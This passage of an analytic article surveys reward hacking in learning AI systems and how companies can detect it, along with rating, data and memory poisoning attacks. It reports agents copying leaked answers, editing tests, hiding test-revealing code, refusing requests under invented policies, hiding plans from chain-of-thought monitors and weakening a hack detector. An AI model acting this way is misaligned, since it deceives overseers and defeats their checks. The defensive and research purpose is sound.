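A system can also improve its score by changing who uses it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) discusses a news recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes, whereas ordinary drift would happen without the system.

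A shift that a system causes in its own data can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and prevents the crash it predicted. The concern is systems with an undesirable incentive to cause such a shift. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learning method would not lead the system to act on it. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for driving away unpredictable readers, although doing so would make its later predictions more accurate.

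Researchers tested whether a change in the training method could reveal a hidden incentive. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its immediate reward by half a point, while cooperating raised its next reward by one point. The agent was meant to consider only the immediate reward, so it should have defected, and with ordinary policy training it nearly always did. The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Under this method, agents often cooperated, because those that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher rewards at selection time.

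In a simulated news service, the same selection method improved accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience usually ended up with only one type of reader. Moving agents between copies of the environment largely prevented the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. The researchers had built the possibility of such shifts into the simulation, so the results show that selection can cause them but not how often it does so in real services.

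A company can introduce this kind of selection without intending to. For example, it might try several versions of a support agent for a month and keep the one with the highest customer satisfaction. Suppose 800 customers have simple problems and 200 have difficult ones. A version that satisfies 90% of the first group and 40% of the second scores 80% overall. A version that does the same but drives away half of the second group scores 84%, although it satisfies 40 fewer customers. It could win the comparison even if each version had learned only from the chat it was handling at the time.

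### Loops that never touch the weights

In-context reward hacking happens when a model's outputs return to it as inputs and its score improves while the quality of its work does not. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored each essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it, for five rounds. The researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same criteria, without seeing the earlier versions.

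With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A separate copy of the judge, which received one essay at a time and none of the previous exchange, gave scores close to the human ones.

The shared history seems to have mattered most. When the judge and the author saw the same number of previous rounds, they drifted away from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan, He and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model with the same history misread the criteria in the same way. A company that uses a judge inside such a loop should therefore at least withhold the agent's history from the judge.

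The effect was smaller in GPT-4, but newer models still have the problem. In *COBALT* (2026), models revised their code in response to incorrect test cases that they could not edit, and even the latest models in the study often followed the wrong feedback. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play the word game Wordle with the solution hidden where they could find it. Each session had ten games, and the model kept its memory between them. Three of the five models exploited the hidden solution, often only after several games. Once a model had done so, it almost always did it again, so memory that helps an agent improve can also preserve a way of cheating.

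*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar exploit by agents in a self-improvement loop. The agents could read files, and their workspace still contained records of earlier evaluations, including the expected answer. They listed the folder, opened the old results and copied the answer word for word.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful ideas.

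OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not published a test that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

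The checks before release gave conflicting results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

OpenAI also ran its safety tests, but those that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and were researching related issues, but none of that work was part of the release process yet. The expert testers were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable numbers and released the update.

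OpenAI then watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since said that it will treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

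OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer. If the answer encourages a rash decision, the person may regret that decision weeks later, after the rating has entered the training data.

### Do real users make gaming harder?

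Cursor accepts that real-time RL increases the risk of reward hacking, since a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and converts it into rewards. But it argues that cheating is "harder for the model to get away with" because real users are trying to get something done and will object, which alerts the company to each attempted hack, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score.

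Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which covers a later version of the agent, offers some support for this. To create practice tasks, Cursor had an agent remove a feature from a working program, then rewarded Composer for rebuilding it. In one task, Composer found a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code's definition from it. Live use rules out this particular cheat because a real user who wants a new feature has no deleted answer for the agent to find.

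The two earlier faults support Cursor's argument less well, because both arose with real users. A bug report is useful only if it reaches someone who can interpret it, and the discarding rule kept bad outcomes on hard tasks out of the reward, however annoyed the users were. Cursor credits its own monitoring with discovering the fault involving clarifying questions.

Cursor's reasoning also depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition Cursor states openly. OpenAI's update shows how this can fail even when users give the ratings themselves. The people in the A/B test liked a model that OpenAI later judged harmful. Users' ratings helped create the fault, and their feedback also helped OpenAI recognise it within days of the full release, but by then the faulty version was already in use.

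How well users keep a system from gaming its reward depends partly on what they can see when they respond. A programmer soon notices code that doesn't run, but may keep code with a security hole for months. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, so training would count the insecure edit as a success. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, since the user will judge a finished result. But it is hard to tell from a single reward for a long run which step was wrong. In Composer 2.5's training, one bad tool call among hundreds hardly affected the final reward, so Cursor had to add separate feedback at the point of the mistake.

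The effect of this training also depends on who suffers from a bad action. A programmer who accepts bad code usually has to repair it, so Cursor's users have a reason to object. A customer who wrongly receives a refund has no such reason, so if the shop trained its agent on customer satisfaction, the agent would get better ratings for paying.

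## How can a company tell that such a system is gaming its training signal?

The shop's refund agent would get better ratings for paying refunds, so the shop can't judge it by those ratings. The shop needs evidence that isn't used to calculate the reward.

### When the reward and real quality diverge

The most direct check is to compare the reward with a measure that isn't used in training. Each week, an employee at the shop could decide 200 randomly chosen refund requests by the current policy, without seeing what the agent did, and then count how often the agent made the same decision. If satisfaction ratings rise over several weeks while agreement falls, the agent is probably granting refunds against policy to get better ratings.

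The standard description of this divergence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the score that the large one, the "gold" model, gave to the same answers. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

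R(d) = d(α − β log d)

- *R* is the gold score, measured from the starting model's score of zero.
- *d* is the distance that training has moved the model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence compares the probability that the trained model gives to its own answers with the probability that the starting model gave them. It is the average of the logarithm of that ratio.
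- *α* sets how much quality improves per unit of distance early on.
- *β* sets how quickly that improvement wears off as the distance grows.

With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.4, quality peaks where log *d* = *α*/*β* − 1 = 1.5, which is near *d* = 4.5.

| Distance *d* | KL divergence | True quality *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

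At a KL divergence of 20, each token in a typical 200-token answer has become only about 10% more probable on average, although the whole answer has become about 500 million times as probable as before. Quality also falls slowly just past its peak, so a company that looks only at the reward has no obvious point to stop.

Nobody knows *α* and *β* in advance, so the company has to measure quality at several points to find the peak. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller *β*, and that more comparisons helped once there were about 2,000. They also tested a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It worked like stopping early and didn't improve quality at a given distance from that model, though they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

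Their analysis also covers training loops on live data. If the company collects fresh feedback and retrains the reward model in *k* rounds, the curve gains *βd* log *k*, under some simplifying assumptions. In the example, four rounds would add about 2.5 at *d* = 4.5, more than the original peak. But fresh feedback only helps if people's ratings reflect what is good for them. Users who enjoy flattery, as some did in the GPT-4o episode, will reward it in every round. The experiment could not test this because its gold model was right by definition.

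### What later experiments changed

Some newer training methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the comparisons, but models trained this way can still game the training signal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to such methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure.

How far it is safe to optimise also depends on how much feedback the company has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises this limit by only about 41%. Optimising further than the data supports risks fitting the reward model's errors. They tested the dependence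 on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although plain log *M* fitted almost as well in some settings. The tests selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a model, so they don't show whether the formula holds for a training loop.

Quality need not rise at all before it falls. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems and rewarded them when a model judge accepted their answers. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for the smaller of the two models, with three of the judges:

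| Judge | Answers the judge accepts, before → after | Answers that are correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four points. In one answer that a judge accepted, the model's working was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, not 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained about five points. The smaller model showed no clear gain even then, so the judge is a better explanation for its falls in accuracy than for its failure to improve.

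The same experiment shows how measuring quality on live outputs can mislead a company about what training achieved. The models sampled their training answers at random, and the accuracy of those answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the cases Wang checked, it rose mostly because the samples had become less random and closer to the model's most probable answer. Users would notice the improvement, but the developer could have achieved it without training by lowering the sampling temperature.

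A held-out measure can fail too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one large model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored answers immediately, the reward rose while the gold score fell, as is familiar from earlier work. When they reasoned first, both scores rose, but the models being trained had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note saying that the refusal was appropriate. The gold judge gave these responses high scores. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where a small model beat the baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

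A company that compared only those two scores would have concluded that training was going well, but reading a handful of answers would have revealed the problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but does not remove it, and calls for evidence independent of both the model and its judge, such as the delivery dates in the shop's order system.

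The judge should also be tested on cases that nobody used to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software projects its developers had tuned it on, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

A held-out measure becomes less reliable when a company uses it to choose which version to release, even if the company never trains on it. If a week's 33 versions were all equally good and the company released the one with the highest held-out score, luck alone would make that version look about two standard errors better than it was. The company should choose versions by one measure and keep another for checking them.

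### Rates of behaviour across versions

A company can learn a lot by counting what each version does, without judging quality. Suppose a coding agent makes an edit in 60% of sessions, and the rate falls by two percentage points in a new version. With 10,000 sessions from the new version, the standard error of the rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or about half a percentage point, so the fall is about four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. If the old rate also comes from 10,000 sessions, the fall is about three standard errors, which is still strong evidence. Repeated sessions from the same users weaken this evidence somewhat.

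A company should compare each version with a fixed reference as well as the previous version. If the editing rate fell by 0.2 points per version, the change between consecutive versions would never trigger an alarm, but at Cursor's pace the rate would fall by two points in about two days.

Detecting a fall in the editing rate is easy once a company tracks it, but choosing to track it before it falls is hard. Jackson and colleagues could see Composer's needless clarifying questions in their monitoring, but a team that tracked only errors and response times would have seen nothing wrong. One way to decide what to track is to go through the reward and list every action that lets the agent avoid a penalty. For most agents these include asking a question, refusing, handing over to a person and running out of time. The company can easily count each of them from traces.

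*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lists exploits that a company can count in its coding agents. Agents may read answers left near the task, alter the code that checks their work, skip or fake steps, exploit weaknesses in how a program reads their output, write special cases for the visible tests, or disrupt the evaluation. Some of these, such as edits to test files, are easy to find in a trace.

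Averages can hide a large change in a small group. If the editing rate falls by 20 points on the hardest tenth of tasks and stays the same elsewhere, the overall rate falls by only two points. The company should break the rate down by difficulty, judged by something it knew before the run started, such as the size of the codebase. A difficulty label based on how the run turned out would depend on the agent's behaviour.

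A changed rate also doesn't prove gaming. Customers may be sending vaguer requests this month, in which case asking more questions would be a good response.

### Accounting for every missing example

Composer could avoid penalties by making broken tool calls, because Cursor dropped them from the training data. Cursor could have caught this by investigating why the number of runs scored didn't match the number started. The invented figures below show how this comparison might look for two versions of an agent.

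| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dropped for an invalid tool call | 150 | 620 |
| Dropped for running out of time | 100 | 130 |
| Dropped because the user gave no feedback | 150 | 150 |
| Runs scored | 9,600 | 9,100 |
| Success rate among scored runs | 80% | 83% |
| Success rate if every dropped run failed | 76.8% | 75.5% |
| Success rate if every dropped run succeeded | 80.8% | 84.5% |

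Version B looks three points better on the usual measure, but its true success rate could be anywhere from 75.5% to 84.5%, so it might be worse than version A. Invalid tool calls quadrupled, so they are the first thing to check. A reviewer can then narrow the range quickly by scoring a random sample of the dropped runs by hand.

Runs in which the agent cheated pose the same question of what to count. The evaluator METR ran into it in June 2026 with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. It hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, for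 instance. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and published three results:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

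The result varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating is scored. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task without cheating, while excluding cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

A company that trains on its own data makes this choice every time it builds a training set, usually without publishing the alternatives. It would do well to choose the rule before seeing the results, and to calculate the success rate all three ways. If the three rates differ widely, the company's conclusion depends heavily on its ability to recognise cheating.

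### A frozen version and a longer wait

A company can keep an old version running without updates to find out whether a change comes from training or from the users. Suppose the shop sends 5% of its customers to a frozen version of the refund agent. If complaints rise only for the updated version, an update is the likely cause, but if they rise equally for both, the cause is probably outside the agent, such as late deliveries. The shop should keep each customer on the same version across chats, because a customer who learns from one version that threats work will use them on the other.

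Changes are slow to detect when only a small group stays on the frozen version. With 10,000 sessions a day and 5% of them on that version, it would take about 11 days to detect a fall from 60% to 58% at three standard errors. Cursor could release more than 50 versions in that time. A larger group would shorten the wait, but more people would be using an outdated agent. The frozen version also keeps any faults it started with, so similar results from the two versions don't show that either is good.

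A company comparing versions also needs to measure outcomes that appear after the first impression, as the GPT-4o update showed. *RLHS* (2025) explains that someone who rates an answer immediately is rating their own prediction of how things will turn out, and the AI system may have influenced that prediction. In the paper's method, evaluators see a simulation of what happens next before they give feedback. According to its theoretical analysis, feedback given in hindsight generally reduces misalignment.

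Companies with live systems can often observe the real outcome. A software company can check whether programmers reverted an edit within 30 days, and the shop can see whether its accountants reject a refund. If a new version is released every five hours, a 30-day outcome arrives 144 versions after the run that caused it, so the company has to record the exact version used in each run. If the company later adds these outcomes to the reward, the agent may learn to game them too, and the company will need to keep other outcomes out of the reward to check for this.

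### What reviewers and model judges find in transcripts

The methods described so far all depend on metrics that someone chose to collect. Reading transcripts is slower, but it can reveal a trick that nobody thought to measure.

In a 2025 OpenAI study of chain-of-thought monitoring, Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model on coding tasks. The model learned to cheat on many tasks, either by ending the program before the tests could fail or by raising an error that made the test software skip them. A GPT-4o monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions.

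*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect gaming on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the tests, which it could read and edit. The researchers hid up to 30% of the tests, watched for changes to the test files, and had model judges read the submitted code. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

On problems with clear specifications, OpenAI's Codex cheated by hard-coding answers in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code in 2.1%. On nine problems where the tests rejected some valid answers, the rates were 44% and 33%. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference suggests that faulty tests encourage cheating.

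Hidden tests wrongly flagged four honest solutions that were too slow or didn't handle an unusual case, and they missed three of Claude Code's shortcuts. Monitoring file changes flagged Gemini several times for deleting a test file after solving the problem correctly. GPT-5 as a judge did best on the clear problems, with one false alarm and no known misses. Across all problems, it missed two of 12 confirmed cases. People mostly reviewed what a detector had flagged, so there may be cases that every detector missed. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger programs, as other work they cite has found.

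Cursor used similar tools when it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. As the model improved, it found increasingly sophisticated workarounds. It recovered deleted code from a cache and once decompiled a Java program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor says "agentic monitoring tools" found and diagnosed these problems, but doesn't report how many cases the tools found or how it checked for ones they missed.

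In a related audit of runs on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Cursor built an agent to read the transcripts and concluded that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. After Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Transcript review shows how often a system takes a shortcut, while removing the shortcut shows how much its score depends on it. If 63% of Opus's successes came from retrieved fixes, those fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of its original score. The score dropped by only 14 points once retrieval became difficult, so the model could evidently solve many of those problems without looking up the answer.

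### Tests built to tempt the system

A company can test whether the agent cheats by simulating an opportunity to do so. The shop could write a simulated customer who asks for a refund on day 41 and threatens a one-star review, then test every new version against that customer 200 times. If the share of runs that end in a refund rises from one version to the next, the agent is learning to buy ratings.

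Thaman built a set of such tests for agents that use tools. Each task takes several steps and can be solved honestly or through a shortcut, such as a file of precomputed answers in a neighbouring folder. Among 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but whose later training was not mainly reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages gaming, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

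All 13 models cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available. Cheating also jumped at the fifth step of a task, the first step whose result the agent couldn't check for itself. A company that tests only easy cases may therefore underestimate how often its system cheats on difficult ones.

The detector in this benchmark applies fixed rules to the logs. In an audit of 50 flagged runs, 94% of the flags were correct, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. But because only 50 unflagged runs were checked, the true share of them containing exploits could still be nearly 6%, close to the average exploit rate of 6.5%.

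In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two model judges classified between 21% and 76% of runs as reward hacking, depending on the agent. Such rates do not predict how often an agent will cheat at work, because the researchers chose how tempting to make the tests. Rates from different tests are not comparable, but they are useful for comparing versions of an agent on the same test.

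A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and Cassano told Sequoia Capital that it may then try tricks to get a better reward. The test would overstate the problem in that case, but understate it if the model behaved better when it suspected that someone was watching.

A company that finds one kind of gaming has reason to look for others. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which it gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from its own production training that it knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat, and according to Thaman's summary, this could spread to deception and sabotage in some evaluations. When Anthropic had the model work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector in 12% of runs. That figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary models would do this, because Anthropic had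 deliberately taught this one about cheating, but the result is still a good reason to prevent agents from accessing the code that monitors them.

### Why a detector stops working once training uses it

If training subtracts points whenever a detector flags a run, an agent can raise its reward either by behaving honestly or by cheating in a way the detector misses, and training reinforces both.

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 runs involve cheating and the detector flags 135 of them. The other 15 keep their full reward, so training makes that kind of cheating more common while it suppresses the rest. After some rounds there might be 75 cheating runs, all of the undetected kind. Cheating has halved, but alerts have fallen from 135 to zero because the detector now catches none of the cheating, down from 90%. The company would reasonably conclude from its alerts that the problem was solved.

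When Baker and colleagues added their monitor's verdict on the chain of thought to the reward, the model eventually learned, with enough training, to keep cheating without writing down its plans. Even without such training, written reasoning doesn't always reveal an exploit. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of the exploits recorded in models with visible reasoning, typically one that presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time, so a monitor looking for a stated plan would miss the other 28%.

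OpenAI avoided training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, which METR praised because it reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would detect something worse. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to evade detection. Fewer incidents could also mean a better model, and METR says outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without deep access to the developer's systems. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

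Another approach is to remove opportunities for gaming instead of penalising it. Thaman restricted which files agents could read, protected the grading code and verified each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. This approach doesn't reward agents for hiding exploits, but a more capable agent may find subtler ones.

Penalties are safer when the check is exact. A tool call is either valid or not, so an agent cannot disguise an invalid one, and Cursor could reasonably penalise Composer's broken calls. An agent can more easily fool a judge that decides whether an edit "looks evasive". If a company trains on such judgements, it should keep a separate detector that never influences the reward, preferably one that uses different evidence.

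Even that detector becomes less reliable if the company keeps discarding versions until one passes. Suppose that 40% of candidate versions are honest, 40% cheat visibly and 20% cheat in a way the detector misses. If the company rejects the visible cheats, one in three of the remaining versions cheats undetected, up from one in five. That is still better than releasing all of them, but a pass is weaker evidence of honesty than it was at the start.

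| Method | Data needed | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out measure | A second measure of quality, unused in training and in choosing versions | A reward that rises while quality stalls or falls | Gaming that fools both measures |
| Behaviour rates | Counts of actions for each version | Shifts in habits, such as fewer edits | Behaviour that nobody counts |
| Accounting for missing examples | Every run started, with a reason for each exclusion | Runs that escape scoring | Bad runs that stay in the data with good scores |
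| Frozen version | Live traffic on a version that never changes | Effects of training, separated from changes in users | Faults that the frozen version shares |
| Delayed outcomes | The version behind each run, and weeks of follow-up | Results that please at first and fail later | Recent faults, and harm that leaves no later record |
| Transcript review | Full traces, and judges or people to read them | New tricks | Cheating that looks like honest work |
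| Tests built to tempt | Simulated tasks with a shortcut and a way to detect its use | Cheating when the opportunity arises | Shortcuts nobody thought of, and models that recognise the test |

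## How can outside manipulation of the training signal be detected?

Even if ratings are a sound measure of customer satisfaction, they can mislead a company when some of the raters aren't ordinary customers. Suppose a group of resellers wants a shop's refund agent to be more lenient. They open accounts, give five stars whenever the agent pays a late refund, and give one star whenever it refuses. The shop has counted the stars correctly, and the agent hasn't exploited a weakness in the measure. A held-out measure might show that refund decisions had got worse, but the shop would find the cause in the data on who gave the ratings, when, and about what.

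Outsiders can influence a system that learns from its use in several ways:

- They can give ratings or reactions that the company turns into a reward.
- They can submit content, such as chats, reviews or code, that becomes training examples.
- They can publish documents that the company later collects for training.
- They can get an agent to save false entries in its long-term memory, which changes its behaviour without any training.

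The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. According to BBC's *Tay*, it soon began denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, blaming a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Recent experiments produce changes in behaviour that are much harder to notice than Tay's.

### False claims taught through ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could teach a model a false claim using only prompts and ratings. An attacker can't write the model's answers, but can prompt it so that some contain the claim, and then rate those up. The researchers simulated this on an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were the attacker's feedback about an imaginary animal, and the rest were ordinary feedback.

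Before the attack, the model picked the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it picked it in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. Its score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked updates only with a standard benchmark would not have noticed the attack.

Adding honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time without malicious ratings, and 73% of the time with 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suspect this is because the malicious ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

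The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them malicious, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception. After only 200 malicious examples, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions contained the planted flaw. The model probably knew the insecure pattern already and only had to learn to prefer it. A second training method gave rates of only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. The paper calls these results comparable, which is rather generous.

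### How few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a very large training set protects a model from poisoning. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase (here, producing gibberish).

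The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Few companies train a model from scratch, so the fine-tuning experiments in the same study are more relevant to most of them. The researchers fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, while poisoned examples taught it to comply after a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

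Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. The results are strong evidence that companies should count poisoned examples instead of calculating their share of the training data, but weaker evidence that 250 documents could make a commercial model do something harmful.

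### Entries planted in an agent's memory

If an agent saves notes for later, an outsider can influence its later behaviour without waiting for the next round of training. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied documents with hidden text that leads an assistant to store a false memory about its user. They tested six current models on 700 pairings of a document with a false memory. When the models managed their own memory, they stored between 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the false memories about preferences and beliefs. For those meant to change an agent's actions, the rates ranged from 6.5% for Sonnet to 97.0% for GPT-5.4.

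The researchers then started new conversations without the document. The ranges below cover the six models.

| Stage | Later request on a related subject | Later request on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| System retrieves the false memory | 90–98% | 3–18% |
| Model acts on it, once retrieved | 42–89% | 0–17% |
| Whole attack succeeds, for preferences and beliefs | 41–74% | 0–1% |
| Whole attack succeeds, for an agent's actions | 3–66% | 0–5% |

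A tester who asked the assistant about something else would therefore almost never discover the false memory.

Shared memory is riskier because one user's entry can affect everyone. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, examined a health-records agent with a memory shared by all staff. An ordinary user tried to make it return one patient's data instead of another's. With GPT-4o-mini and an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. With six legitimate entries already stored, two of them about the same patient, the rate fell to about 7%. It rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three. The study used only one pair of patients, but it suggests that attacks on empty test systems exaggerate the danger to long-running systems.

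### What has happened in live systems

The best evidence from live systems also concerns memory. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to try to plant recommendations in AI assistants. Typically, a reader clicks a button labelled "Summarize with AI", and the assistant opens with a request that also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. The senders were all real businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft says the effectiveness of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported earlier.

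Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three assistants' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. Because the attacks were chosen from those that had already worked in their experiments, these figures show that live products are vulnerable but not how often an attack would succeed.

The successful attacks on ratings described above were simulations on small open models, but the conditions for such an attack also exist in live systems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot. Users give one to about 0.1% of messages, and the researchers used these reactions without major filtering. At that rate, a million messages yield about 1,000 reactions, so 50 people adding 20 each could supply half the new total. Meta's service collects far more reactions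 than this, and the training also used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which would limit the damage.

### Limiting the influence of each account

Suppose the shop collects 10,000 ratings in a week, and 1,000 of them (10%) come from 50 of the resellers' accounts, which give 20 ratings each. If the shop counts at most two ratings per account, only 100 of the resellers' ratings count. If honest customers rarely give more than two, nearly all of their 9,000 ratings still count, and the resellers' share falls to about 1%.

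| Situation | Resellers' ratings | Honest ratings | Resellers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 accounts, no cap | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
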